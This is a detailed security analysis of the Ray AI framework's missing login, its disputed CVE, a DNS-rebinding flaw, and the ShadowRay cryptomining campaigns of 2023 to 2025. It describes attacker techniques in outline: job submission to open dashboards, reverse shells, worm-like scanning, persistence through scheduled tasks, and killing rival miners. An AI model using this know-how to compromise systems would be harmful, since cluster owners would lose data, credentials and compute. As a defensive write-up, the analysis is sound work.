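Even owners who know that a Ray cluster must be isolated can find it hard to check whether theirs is. In March 2024 Anyscale, which maintains Ray, released a script that lists the ports Ray is using on a node and has an outside server try to connect to them. Anyscale acknowledged that a clean result doesn't guarantee that nothing is open, since a firewall or router may forward traffic from a different external port. It also said that a warning doesn't prove the cluster is exploitable, because the script doesn't check whether the program listening on a port is Ray or whether that program requires a login. The script's inability to confirm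 isolation is a serious weakness if isolation is the only defense.

Anyscale offered no evidence that a login would make users careless. What is known about Jupyter points the other way. Nearly all the notebook servers that Aqua Security found on Shodan asked for a login. Plenty of people had put a notebook server where strangers could find it, but the default login kept most of the strangers out. (Perhaps fewer of them would have done so if Jupyter had no login. That is Anyscale's point, and the count can't test it.)

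Protect AI, a security firm often listed among the critics, published a working attack on the Jobs interface in November 2023, but according to Bishop Fox it did not call the lack of a login a vulnerability. Bearchell had sent two reports on the subject to Protect AI's bug-reporting platform, which closed them because Anyscale regarded the behavior as intended.

Anyscale was right that Ray needs an isolated network, but its argument that Ray therefore needs no login is much weaker. Anyscale partly conceded this from the start. In a November 2023 post, it acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an extra layer of defense, which users did not get for nearly two years.

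### What the "disputed" label changed

When a software maker rejects a report, the CVE catalog can mark the entry as disputed. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy of Ray's entry in a database of open-source flaws, was still marked as disputed in August 2026. It also includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray isn't meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

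Oligo argued that the label hid the flaw from scanners, the programs that companies use to search their systems for known problems. Some evidence supports this. Tenable, which makes the widely used scanner Nessus, did not publish its check for the flaw, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), until April 19, 2024, nearly five months after the entry appeared and about three weeks after Anyscale acknowledged reports of attacks. But Tenable gives no reason for the timing, which may have had nothing to do with the label.

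Some scanners cover the flaw despite its "disputed" label. Tenable's check rates it critical, and GitLab, a code-hosting company, includes it in the database behind its own scanner. A more basic problem is that many scanners compare installed software versions with a list of vulnerable ones, but the danger to a Ray cluster depends on who can reach it, which can't be determined from a version number. The CVE entry's description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two that Bishop Fox examined, although later versions also lacked a login. Ray had no built-in token login until version 2.52.0, so upgrading to an earlier version didn't add one.

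### A login that owners had to switch on

Anyscale announced the login on November 21, 2025. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that every Ray server component "now enforces authentication" and that the feature would ship at first as "an opt-out". An opt-out feature is normally on unless the owner turns it off.

Token authentication was in fact off by default in Ray 2.52.0. The same announcement describes a setting that turns tokens on and says they will become the default for all clusters in future releases, which implies they weren't the default yet. Anyscale also asked users to enable authentication themselves in *Introducing KubeRay v1.5*, about its tool for running Ray on Kubernetes. "Opt-out" was probably a mistake for "opt-in", but it could lead a reader to upgrade to 2.52.0, do nothing more and wrongly believe the cluster had a login.

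Within a week the default had its own CVE number, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classes it as an insecure default and credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In practice the exposure is the same as in 2023, so the two entries are not separate ways into a cluster. The new criticism is narrower but harder to dismiss, because by late 2025 Ray had a login and shipped with it turned off, whereas in 2023 Anyscale could say that a login was not part of Ray's design.

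Ray's developers are changing the default in stages.

| Ray version | What happens if the owner changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Ray has no token login |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | The token login exists but is off |
| From 2.59 | The login is on for a new local cluster that a Python script starts. A head node started from the command line uses a token if the machine already has one; otherwise it logs a warning and starts without a login |
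| From 2.61 | The login is on for every cluster |

Version 2.61 had apparently not come out by late November 2026. On November 16, the documentation for released versions still advised owners to distribute tokens before upgrading to it, though Ray's development documentation of November 22 already described the new behavior as standard. The change in 2.59 helps people who run Ray on their own computers, but it does little for the multi-node clusters that interest miners most.

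The new default applies only to Ray versions that include it, so a cluster left untouched since 2024 will stay as open as it was. On versions 2.52 to 2.60, an owner can turn on token authentication manually, but has to give the same token to every node and client.

Under Ray 2.61, a head node started from the command line won't start if it can't find a token, and a mismatch between machines will cause a rejected connection rather than silently restoring open access. This design is safer, but it will break some clusters on the day of the upgrade, and some hurried owners will probably use the one setting that turns the login off again.

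### A web page that can reach a private cluster

Anyscale assumed that anyone able to send a request to the dashboard was already inside the protected network. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that became public in November 2025, breaks that assumption by letting a web page send the request through the browser of someone inside the network.

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another. The attack gets around this with DNS rebinding, which abuses the directory (DNS) that turns a site's name into a numerical address. The attacker first points the site's name to their own server, which delivers the malicious page, and then points it to the visitor's machine. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats both addresses as the same site and lets the page send requests to whatever is running on the machine, including Ray.

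To block requests from browsers, Ray refused job submissions if the label identifying the sender began with "Mozilla", as it does for all common browsers. But Firefox and Safari let a page's code replace that label. According to OSV's advisory for this flaw, *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), Chrome prevented this only because a bug made it depart from the web standard.

A researcher at Oligo first suggested changing the label. Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, added the rebinding step and built a demonstration that opened the calculator on the visitor's computer. He got it to work several times on Macs, using different home networks around Seattle, though it sometimes took more than one try. The attack only requires the developer to open a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, while Ray is running.

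The same method can reach a Ray cluster elsewhere on a private company network, even if the cluster has no public address and its firewall blocks every connection from outside, which most people would consider isolated. The request comes from an employee's browser, so an ordinary firewall doesn't stop it. A login would, because the page doesn't have the token.

Strict isolation still stops this attack, either by preventing any machine with a web browser from connecting to the cluster or by making everyone pass through a proxy with its own login. The attacker also has to know or guess the cluster's address and needs someone with the right browser to visit the page. A criminal who wants many GPUs quickly would probably do better by scanning the internet for open dashboards.

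Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw but left a related one. Ray's check on browsers covered requests that submit or change something, but not those that delete. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026), a web page that could reach the dashboard could therefore delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that makes models available to users. Attackers could not mine cryptocurrency this way, but deleting a training job can waste many accelerator-hours. Version 2.54.0 fixed the bug. Both bugs come from checking for browsers one kind of request at a time, and they would matter far less if every request needed a token.

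### Attempts and successes

On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until August 20 to fix it or stop using the software, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The listing is a good reason to upgrade, but it is little evidence of how often the attack has worked. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports active exploitation without naming a victim. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, quotes a fuller account from the network-security firm Aviatrix, in which an intruder moves through a network, steals data and disrupts operations. The quoted passage gives no victim, date or place, so it could just as easily describe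 a hypothetical attack.

The best-documented attempts probably failed. *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho's report for the security firm Bitsight, describes a network of hijacked devices whose operators tried 174 different exploits on Bitsight's honeypots between May 2025 and February 2026. One exploit, for CVE-2025-62593, arrived on November 24, 2025, two days before the flaw's CVE entry appeared, because a demonstration of the attack was already public.

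The operators had copied the attack incorrectly. It depends on removing the word "Mozilla" from the start of the browser label, but their version began the label with that word, so any Ray server with the browser check would have refused the request. They had made a similar mistake in May 2025, when their first recorded exploit used the wrong data format and they withdrew it after 12 minutes.

The attempts also seem to have come directly from the botnet's own servers, not through a visitor's browser. If so, they didn't test the route into private networks. A direct request to an exposed dashboard needs no trick, and if the operators had left out the word "Mozilla", the request would have exploited the same missing login as in 2023. RondoDox installs the XMRig miner on machines it infects, so a working version could have led to mining on Ray clusters.

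Later accounts omit that the botnet's exploit was faulty. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026), for example, reports that the botnet's operators added the flaw to their toolkit within days of disclosure. A reader would naturally take this as evidence that clusters were compromised, but Godinho had recorded only attempts on decoys. CISA acted nearly nine months after the botnet's first attempt, so it may have had other evidence.

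An agency that met CISA's deadline by installing Ray 2.52.0 blocked attacks through the browser. But unless it also turned on token login, its Jobs interface would still run code for anyone who could reach port 8265 directly.

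## The first ShadowRay campaign, 2023–2024

Attackers had been running commands through port 8265 on other people's Ray clusters since at least September 2023, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published on March 26, 2024. Oligo's researchers, Avi Lumelsky, Guy Kaplan and Gal Elbaz, found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which contained a miner or a connection that let an attacker control a machine remotely. They named Ray's missing login ShadowRay, and the name soon came to cover the attacks as well.

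### How Oligo could read the attackers' commands

The report doesn't explain how the researchers found the clusters. They put the number of exposed internet addresses at around 500 in TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, so they almost certainly scanned for open dashboards or looked them up in a search engine such as Shodan.

The next step is clearer because Ray recorded the attackers' commands. They submitted jobs the same way the owners did, and a Ray dashboard lists submitted jobs with their commands, which anyone can read without a login. Lumelsky said the Jobs interface contained traces "showing exactly how the attackers did what they did", as reported in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024).

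These command histories are better evidence of real losses than the decoy logs that provide most of what is known about Jupyter attacks, because the commands had run on working clusters. On at least one cluster, a model was answering a user's query while the researchers watched. The miners' start-up commands also included the attacker's mining pool and account. The researchers found one such account on the pool's public leaderboard, so the pool had accepted work from it.

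Commands that an attacker types into a remote command line don't go through Ray, however, so they don't appear in its job history. Oligo Security fills part of this gap with other material, including one machine's command history, open connections to mining pools and the output of Nvidia's status program. It doesn't explain whether this material came from the attackers' own jobs, owners who asked for help or another source. The report also doesn't mention honeypots, although Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledged some among the exposed servers in their 2025 scans.

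### From a test job to a miner

Oligo doesn't follow any single cluster from start to finish, so the likely order of an attack comes from jobs found on different machines.

The attacker first tested whether a cluster would run a stranger's code by sending it a short Python program encoded as letters and digits in base64, which hides code from a casual reader but can be reversed without a key. When Ray ran it, the program looked up an internet name belonging to Interactsh, a free public service that reports such lookups to whoever set up the name. From the report, the attacker learned that the code had run and where.

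Because Interactsh is a public service, the attackers did not need to run their own server, which investigators could have traced. Security testers use it for the same purpose, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a cluster's history contains only this test, an outsider ran code on it, but that person may have been a researcher.

The attackers then opened reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker a command line. Firewalls usually allow outgoing connections even when they block incoming ones. The attackers could already run any command as a Ray job, but a shell is quicker to use and can stay open after the owner blocks internet access to the dashboard.

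The oldest reverse shell that Oligo Security found ran on September 5, 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox privately reported the missing login to Anyscale and almost three months before the flaw became public. Oligo also cites public scan records in which an address had been accepting connections on "the target port" since the same day. An open port shows only exposure, so the shell is the stronger evidence. The first miner Oligo noticed dates from February 21, 2024, and nothing in the report links the person who opened the September shell to the people who installed miners five months later. (Oligo's claim that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months starts from the September date.)

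On at least one machine, the intruders downloaded a script that was meant to give them administrator rights. It relied on sudo, a standard Linux tool for running commands as administrator, which that machine didn't have. None of the 59 malware scanners on the website VirusTotal flagged the script, perhaps because it came from a public code repository. Intruders wouldn't have needed it on many of the clusters, which already ran with full administrator rights.

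The attackers' last step was to run XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Some copies ran entirely in memory, so a search of the files on disk would have missed them.

Oligo Security believed the attackers were "probably part of a well-established hacking group" because of the scale of the attacks and the way they unfolded. It had seen the same techniques on many clusters. But the techniques were easy to copy, and Oligo's report lists several mining pools and several servers receiving reverse shells. One machine was running more than one copy of XMRig, possibly because rival intruders were using it. The attacks may therefore have been the work of several groups using the same open port, rather than a single campaign.

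### Which miners used the GPU

The report lists three kinds of miner but not the hardware each one used. Most of that hardware can be inferred from the coins and pools.

XMRig, which can mine on either CPUs or GPUs, was connected on these clusters to a pool for Zephyr, a coin derived from Monero that uses the same proof-of-work algorithm, RandomX. XMRig was therefore almost certainly mining on the CPUs, as was the second miner, a Java program that also connected to a Zephyr pool.

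NBMiner, the third, runs only on GPUs. Oligo shows attackers downloading it and starting it in the background, but not how long it ran or how much it earned. One pool on Oligo's list serves Neurai, a small coin that uses Ravencoin's GPU algorithm, KAWPOW, which supports the idea that some attackers wanted GPU time. Most of the other pool addresses that identify a coin or algorithm are for Zephyr or RandomX.

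Oligo Security nevertheless states that most nodes had GPUs and that attackers used these for mining. Most nodes may well have had GPUs. Oligo identifies those in one compromised machine as A6000s, professional Nvidia cards that were out of stock at the time. The claim that attackers mined with the GPUs rests mainly on NBMiner, and the report doesn't give the number of clusters that ran it. Judging by the coins mined, much of the mining probably used the CPUs of expensive GPU machines. The valuation of almost a billion dollars that made the report famous is for the machines, so it doesn't show how much of the mining used their GPUs.

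### Secrets the attackers could reach

Programs often receive passwords through environment variables, which are settings the system passes to them at startup. On one compromised machine, the Ray process's environment variables included credentials for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, the messaging service Slack and a database. An attacker's job runs inside the same cluster, often with the same rights, so it can also read the credentials.

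Across the clusters, Oligo's researchers also found:

- access to cloud accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Lambda Labs
- private keys for logging in to other machines, in one case all the machines in a cluster
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, that allowed their holder to add or replace models
- administrator access to Kubernetes, through the program that manages Ray there

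The researchers could see these secrets, so the attackers could have taken them, but there is much less evidence that they did. The only theft that Oligo Security documents from the job histories is of password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores users' passwords. Attackers printed the file containing them several times. Normally only an administrator can read this file, so those jobs must have been running with high privileges. The hashes may not have been very useful, since the file often has no usable passwords in a container.

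The report contains no example of an attacker draining a Stripe account, copying a customer database or spending a victim's OpenAI credits. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that it wasn't possible to know exactly what the attackers had done with the information. This absence is weak evidence that nothing happened, because using a stolen database password from another machine would leave no trace in Ray's job list.

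Attackers on a production cluster could have copied a model, changed its answers or tampered with its training. Oligo warns of all three but doesn't report any cases.

Later accounts reported some of these possibilities as fact. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* describes the attackers as "stealing a trove of information" that includes database credentials and Stripe tokens. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* says the incident allowed attackers to corrupt AI models. Oligo's own wording encouraged this, since it wrote that a trove of sensitive information "has been leaked", although most of the items it then listed had only been exposed.

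### The victims and the warnings they received

Oligo did not name any victims. It said they were in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma, and also mentioned medical companies, video-analytics companies and "elite educational institutions". Its report names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as well-known users of Ray, but this is not evidence that attackers got into their clusters.

The researchers told Forbes that the victims included at least three very well-known organizations and dozens of smaller ones, according to Audacy's summary of the story, *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*. That title is misleading because the attackers came in through Ray, and Slack and OpenAI were involved only because the clusters exposed tokens for their services. A Slack spokesperson called the matter "an unfortunate incident" and expressed sympathy for any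 affected customers, but did not confirm that anyone had misused a token.

Oligo Security says it notified numerous companies, offered them help, and reported the OpenAI tokens it had found through OpenAI's bug-reporting program. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that several companies had since closed off their clusters with Oligo's help, but hundreds of servers were still exposed. Neither account includes the number of owners who replied. Closing a cluster to the internet doesn't remove an intruder who already has a reverse shell or a copied key, so an owner would also have to look for both and replace every password the cluster had held.

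### Thousands of servers or hundreds of clusters

Oligo and others published several figures within a few days, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Compromised servers | Oligo's report |
| Hundreds | Compromised clusters | Oligo's report |
| Hundreds | Exposed companies | Oligo's report |
| Around 500 | Exposed internet addresses | Oligo's statement to TechTarget |
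| Hundreds to thousands | Servers in each of most clusters | Lumelsky's statement to Help Net Security |
| 315 | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard | Censys' scan |

The first four figures fit together if "server" means any node in a cluster. Lumelsky said that each cluster used one public address, so about 500 addresses would mean about 500 exposed clusters, belonging to hundreds of companies. If attackers had got into 300 of these, and each had ten nodes, the total would be 3,000 servers. However, Oligo's phrase "thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers" would then be inaccurate, because only one machine in each cluster faced the internet. (The report's opening summary also mentions "thousands of companies and servers", which 500 addresses can hardly support as a count of companies.)

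Lumelsky's figure for the size of the clusters doesn't fit Oligo's total of "thousands" of servers. Even if only 200 clusters were compromised and just over half of them had 200 servers each, the total would exceed 20,000, and less cautious assumptions lead to hundreds of thousands. A few very large clusters among many small ones would explain the numbers better. According to Audacy, the three best-known victims may have had "thousands of compromised machines", which could account for most of the total.

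Some of the nodes described as "compromised" may never have run an attacker's code. An attacker who started a miner with a simple command, without requesting resources on other machines through Ray, may have used only one node in a cluster of fifty. Oligo doesn't say whether it counted only the nodes that had run an attacker's code or every node in each cluster that an attacker had entered.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, provides the only separate count. Its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports 315 "affected" hosts on March 28, two days after Oligo's report. "Affected" means that the dashboard was visible from the internet. The count is lower than Oligo's 500, perhaps because some owners had reacted to the news or because the two companies recognized dashboards differently, but it supports the claim that hundreds were exposed.

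Some of the 315 hosts may not have run a stranger's job. Censys found a login page on 77% of the hosts, although Ray itself had no login at the time. Some of those pages may have protected the dashboard, and others may have belonged to other programs on the same machine. Afghanistan had the second-largest number of hosts, ahead of the United States and China. It is unlikely to have had so many Ray clusters, so decoys or wrongly located addresses may have inflated the count.

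### No independent confirmation of the break-ins

Censys confirms exposure only. For the break-ins themselves, the other accounts depend on Oligo.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) is the most official-looking of them. It is entry C0045 in the catalog of attack campaigns kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government. The entry lists ten techniques the attackers used, including mining on GPUs. MITRE cites a single source for all ten, which it identifies as Oligo's March 2024 report. The entry gives the campaign's last sighting as March 2024, but that is the month Oligo published its report, so the date isn't evidence that the attacks stopped then.

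MITRE has a separate catalog of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the ATLAS case study of ShadowRay. It repeats Oligo's seven-month figure and valuation, and adds no new observations.

Anyscale told Help Net Security that it had received no reports of malicious activity from users or customers. This is weak evidence against Oligo's account, because Anyscale's hosted clusters required a login and users of the free version of Ray had no particular reason to tell Anyscale about a break-in. When Anyscale released its port-checking script, it referred to "reports of malicious activity" but attributed the evidence to Oligo.

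CISA assessed the flaw on March 29, three days after Oligo's report. The official CVE record shows that CISA rated exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a working demonstration was public. CISA didn't use its higher category for active attacks. The agency may not have reviewed Oligo's evidence by then, but its assessment can't be used to confirm Oligo's report.

*AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026), a study for another security company, TXOne Networks, dates the first attempts that the company's systems recorded to April and May 2024, after Oligo's report. There were few of them, and most tried to open reverse shells. The lack of earlier records doesn't contradict Oligo, because an attacker who took targets from a search engine would never have touched TXOne's systems unless they looked like Ray clusters. But the evidence for the attacks from September 2023 to March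 2024 comes from Oligo alone. The job histories show specific commands that ran, which is good evidence that the break-ins happened. The evidence for how many there were is much weaker, and nobody else has been able to check the number.

### What "first known" can mean

Oligo Security called ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads "through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure". Attackers had already run cryptocurrency miners on Kubeflow clusters in 2020 and 2021, so the claim holds only if those attacks did not exploit vulnerabilities. Microsoft had blamed the 2020 attacks on misconfigured dashboards, whereas Ray's lack of authentication had an entry in the CVE catalog. Anyscale, however, said that the Ray clusters were misconfigured too, which would leave little reason to treat the two cases differently.

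Oligo could also point to a difference in what was at risk. Microsoft described attackers who used Kubeflow clusters for computing power, while the Ray intruders could reach live models and the credentials around them. In both cases, though, the attackers' main known activity was mining cryptocurrency. R Street Institute leaves out the condition about vulnerabilities and describes ShadowRay as reportedly the first observed campaign that "targets AI workloads". That broader claim is hard to defend, since the Kubeflow attackers of 2021 had already launched a GPU miner through a tool built for machine learning.

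## ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–2025

Nearly 20 months after its first report on Ray, Oligo described another wave of attacks that exploited the same missing login. Lumelsky and Elbaz published the report, on what they called ShadowRay 2.0, on November 18, 2025. They attributed the attacks to "entirely new threat actors", chiefly one who went by IronErn440 on the code-hosting site GitLab. Like their predecessors, these attackers got in by sending a job to an open dashboard, a method they took from demonstrations other people had put online.

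Once inside a cluster, the attackers used it to look for others, ran their code on every machine they could reach through Ray, and kept updating the malware on those machines.

The campaign's start date is unclear. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that it "could have been active since September 2024", but the attacks they describe are from 2025. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* states the September 2024 date as fact. *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, a follow-up by Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), contains the earliest dated command. On July 26, 2025, a compromised Ray cluster logged a download from a server that the two researchers connect with the same attackers. The firm evidence therefore covers about four months, from late July to mid-November 2025.

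### How one cluster led to the next

A compromised cluster scanned the internet for other Ray dashboards and sent each one the attackers' test job. When a machine ran the job, the attackers sent it the full malware, and the new victim started scanning too.

Lumelsky and Elbaz call this "essentially" a self-propagating worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A worm needs a way to find the next machine and a way to run there. Many worms exploit a programming error to run, but these attackers didn't need a new flaw because Ray's Jobs interface ran code for anyone who submitted it.

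A better objection is that the attackers sent the full malware themselves. If a person did this by hand, the victims only helped find targets, but if a server did it automatically after each successful test, the whole system could spread without an operator. Oligo believed the campaign was automated, citing the attackers' stealth and quick recovery from takedowns, but these are weak evidence of how each infection happened. "Worm-like", which the report also uses, is probably the safer description.

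The report also claims "exponential growth" but gives no count of infections over time. Such growth couldn't have lasted long, because the number of exploitable clusters is limited and the victims' scans would increasingly have found clusters already infected. Search engines such as Shodan already list exposed dashboards, so the attackers probably gained more from spreading the scans over many victims' addresses, since defenders can easily notice and block a single address that scans the whole internet.

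### A job for every node

Ray normally decides which node runs a task, but a user can assign a task to a particular node. The attackers' program retrieved a list of the cluster's nodes from Ray and assigned a job to each running node. Each job downloaded a script from GitLab and ran it.

The program tried to use every machine in a cluster, so there is less doubt than in the first campaign about how many machines the attackers used. A job could still fail, for instance on a node that could not reach GitLab, so the number of nodes in a cluster is an upper limit on the number that ran the malware.

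Ray's error messages helped the attackers correct their mistakes. When a job failed, the messages appeared in the same job history where Oligo read the attackers' commands. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the attackers ran into permission errors, changed their code and succeeded on the next attempt.

The attackers also preferred large machines. Some versions of their code looked for at least four CPUs, and they later raised the minimum to eight. Their script labeled a machine with eight or more CPUs and full administrator rights a "VERY GOOD BOY". A CPU threshold fits the Monero mining of the campaign's first phase, although the code also counted GPUs.

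### Updates and takedowns

On infected machines, the attackers set up a scheduled task that downloaded a script from their public GitLab page every 15 minutes and ran it. If an owner deleted the miner but missed the task, the miner would return within 15 minutes. The task also let the attackers change the malware on every infected machine by editing one file. Victims in China received a separate version that fetched its files through a proxy, probably because some foreign sites are hard to reach from there.

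A public code host is convenient for this because firewalls are unlikely to block a site that many companies' developers use every day. The attackers' files were also public, so Oligo's researchers were able to compare the versions from November 2 and November 4 and see each change.

GitLab removed the account and its files on November 5, after Oligo reported them. It had also blocked another account, whose name the attackers had left in a comment. On November 10 the attackers set up a new page on GitHub, which Oligo discovered because a compromised cluster had received a job pointing to it. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, and the attackers opened another within two hours. CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* quotes a GitHub spokesperson confirming that the company had removed accounts, without saying how many or when.

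The attackers recovered faster the second time. Oligo took the speed as a sign of automation, but a person with a saved copy of the files could open an account and upload them in a few minutes.

The takedowns may have interrupted the mining less than these gaps suggest, because a miner that is already running can keep running without the page it came from. Losing the page stopped the updates and the automatic reinfection, but the attackers still had remote command lines on some machines and had added their own login keys. They could also have submitted a new job with the new address through any dashboard that was still open, and only the clusters' owners could close the dashboards.

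The attackers downloaded miners from GitHub projects that contained only ready-to-run programs, with no source code. One project seemed to have been online for more than six years.

### Rival miners on the same machines

Part of the malware attacked other criminals' miners. It killed processes with the names of common mining programs and any process that used more than 25% of the CPU, but spared miners whose start-up command contained the attackers' own pool address. It also blocked connections to rival pools, so a competitor's miner that survived or came back would have had nowhere to send its work.

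The pool was open to the public, so a rival who also used it would have escaped this check. That may be why the attackers changed the identifying pattern between November 2 and November 4, although Oligo doesn't give a reason.

In the job logs, Oligo saw attackers killing miners that were running on compromised clusters. This is better evidence of rivals than the presence of code that kills other miners, because attackers may include such code without knowing whether any rivals are there. The Hacker News (2025) describes the tactic as widespread among cryptojacking groups, and the attacker whom Sysdig found on an Open WebUI server used a script that searched for other miners every three seconds. Oligo also found remote command lines connected to servers in seven countries. That could mean several groups were involved, but one group could have rented all of those servers, and Oligo acknowledged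 that multiple connections might be backups.

If several groups did use the same clusters, adding up their victims would overstate the total. For example, if three groups each broke into the same 100 clusters and were reported separately, the reports would add up to 300 victims, three times the real number. Two miners that share a processor divide its computing time between them, so adding up what each could have mined with the whole machine would count the same hours twice.

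The fighting also makes it hard to tell when an intrusion ended. A group may lose a cluster after a few hours because a rival has killed its miner, while the owner's machines go on mining for someone else. Lumelsky and Elbaz report in their follow-up that on November 2, 2025, every remote connection from one compromised Ray cluster to one attacker's server ended at once. They don't give the cause. The owner may have restarted the cluster or shut the attackers out, or a rival may have cut the connections.

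Some attackers also changed the firewall to stop others from breaking in by the same route. If this blocked outside access to the dashboard, a scan would no longer have counted the cluster as exposed, even though it was still mining. An owner who tested it from outside might have concluded it was safe.

Like the Sobolan script on Jupyter, the 25% rule could also kill the owner's programs. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers often killed legitimate work. A training job that is killed may lose all progress since its last saved copy.

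### Signs that a language model wrote the code

Oligo described the campaign as attackers using "AI to attack AI". Calling the target AI is reasonable, since Ray clusters often run AI systems. The claim that the attackers used AI is based on how the code looks.

The scripts contained docstrings, which are short descriptions that explain code to people reading it, and messages that served no purpose. The attackers had encoded the scripts but left these explanations inside. One comment read, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", which sounds like a reply to someone who has asked for a change. Oligo also cited the code's structure and error handling. The later version on GitHub had a long list of changes and headings in capital letters.

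Taken together, these signs make it likely that a language model wrote or edited at least some of the scripts, though none is conclusive. Someone writing a mining script in a hurry has little reason to document it carefully, but language models do this unless told not to. The attackers removed all the comments in one change, perhaps because they had noticed that the comments looked odd. However, people write comments too, and criminals copy code from people who write them.

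Oligo doesn't identify a language model or show any prompts the attackers gave one, and nothing in the code suggests that a model chose the targets or ran the attacks. The claim also covers only the scripts. In the second phase, the attackers used a program that unpacked itself in an unusual way and called the operating system's kernel directly, which many security products fail to notice. Oligo doesn't attribute this program to a language model.

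Uri Katz, Oligo's director of research, later gave another reason in CyberScoop's *Open-source software’s archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought*. He said the malware had adapted unusually fast to the machines it ran on, "clearly with the help of AI". A model would speed up such changes. However, the attackers could read the error messages from every failed job and publish a fix to all their victims, so a competent programmer could also have worked fast. Oligo doesn't compare the pace with a similar campaign whose attackers wrote the code themselves.

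### The largest clusters and the GPU miner

The largest victims Oligo showed belong to the second phase, after the move to GitHub. One cluster had more than a thousand active nodes, and 60% of it was running at full CPU load. The report's heading refers to clusters with "thousands" of nodes, but the description of this cluster supports only "more than a thousand". Lumelsky and Elbaz valued the hardware at millions of dollars a year at list price.

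Some of the CPU load may have come from the owner's work. A cluster of that size is built for large jobs, so full load on many nodes would be expected on a busy day. The cluster had certainly run an attacker's job, but the load figure alone doesn't show how much of the cluster's time went to the attacker or whether any GPUs were mining.

Another compromised cluster had a terabyte of memory. On one server, the attackers could access a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets.

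The reports don't say how many clusters of each size the attackers entered. Oligo found more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers but, as CyberScoop notes, had confirmed only a portion of them as vulnerable or compromised. SecurityWeek did not distinguish exposed servers from compromised ones. Oligo had written that many of the exposed servers belonged to start-ups and research labs, but SecurityWeek reported that many such servers "have been compromised".

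The attackers also changed their miner in the second phase. In the first, they had mostly used XMRig to mine Monero, and the evidence that they used GPUs is ambiguous. The new script ran Nvidia's status program to check whether a machine had a GPU. The attackers also had a copy of Rigel, a GPU miner, and one of their second-phase scripts contained the address of a mining pool for Zano, a coin that only GPUs can mine.

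This is the best evidence that IronErn440 wanted GPU time and had a working way to use it. The attackers' hash rate in a new pool also rose during this phase, so the pool was accepting work from some of their machines. But Oligo doesn't say which coin that pool handled or how many machines ran Rigel. The second phase had lasted only eight days when Oligo published its report, and the attackers had been using XMRig for longer.

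### TeamPCP and the campaign's course in 2026

In August 2026 Lumelsky and Elbaz changed their attribution of ShadowRay 2.0 to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had become notorious that year for planting malicious code in widely used open-source software.

The attribution has two parts. The first uses GitLab login records to connect IronErn440 to the break-ins. From October 15 to November 2, 2025, a compromised Ray cluster had remote connections to an internet address. Between November 2 and 4, someone logged in to the IronErn440 account from that address, and on November 16 the address began receiving connections from a second victim. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the address served both purposes "simultaneously", but their dates show one use after the other, overlapping by at most one day. The connection is still strong, since an address is very unlikely to pass from one criminal to another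 on the same day. It is also one of the few pieces of evidence about the campaign that didn't come from Oligo alone.

The download of July 26, 2025 connects these attackers to TeamPCP, because it came from a web domain that TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed as its official website. This is good evidence that someone in TeamPCP had attacked that cluster, but weaker evidence about the campaign as a whole, because Oligo had reported several groups competing for the same machines.

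TeamPCP may also be too loose a group for its name to identify the people responsible. Austin Larsen of Google's threat-intelligence group told Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, that it was "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator" but a community of skilled individuals. Lumelsky and Elbaz couldn't tell whether the similarities they found, some dating back to 2020, came from one group that changed its name, from shared members or from close cooperation. MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamPCP* (2026) dates the group only to "at least September 2025", but MITRE created the entry three weeks before Oligo published its new evidence.

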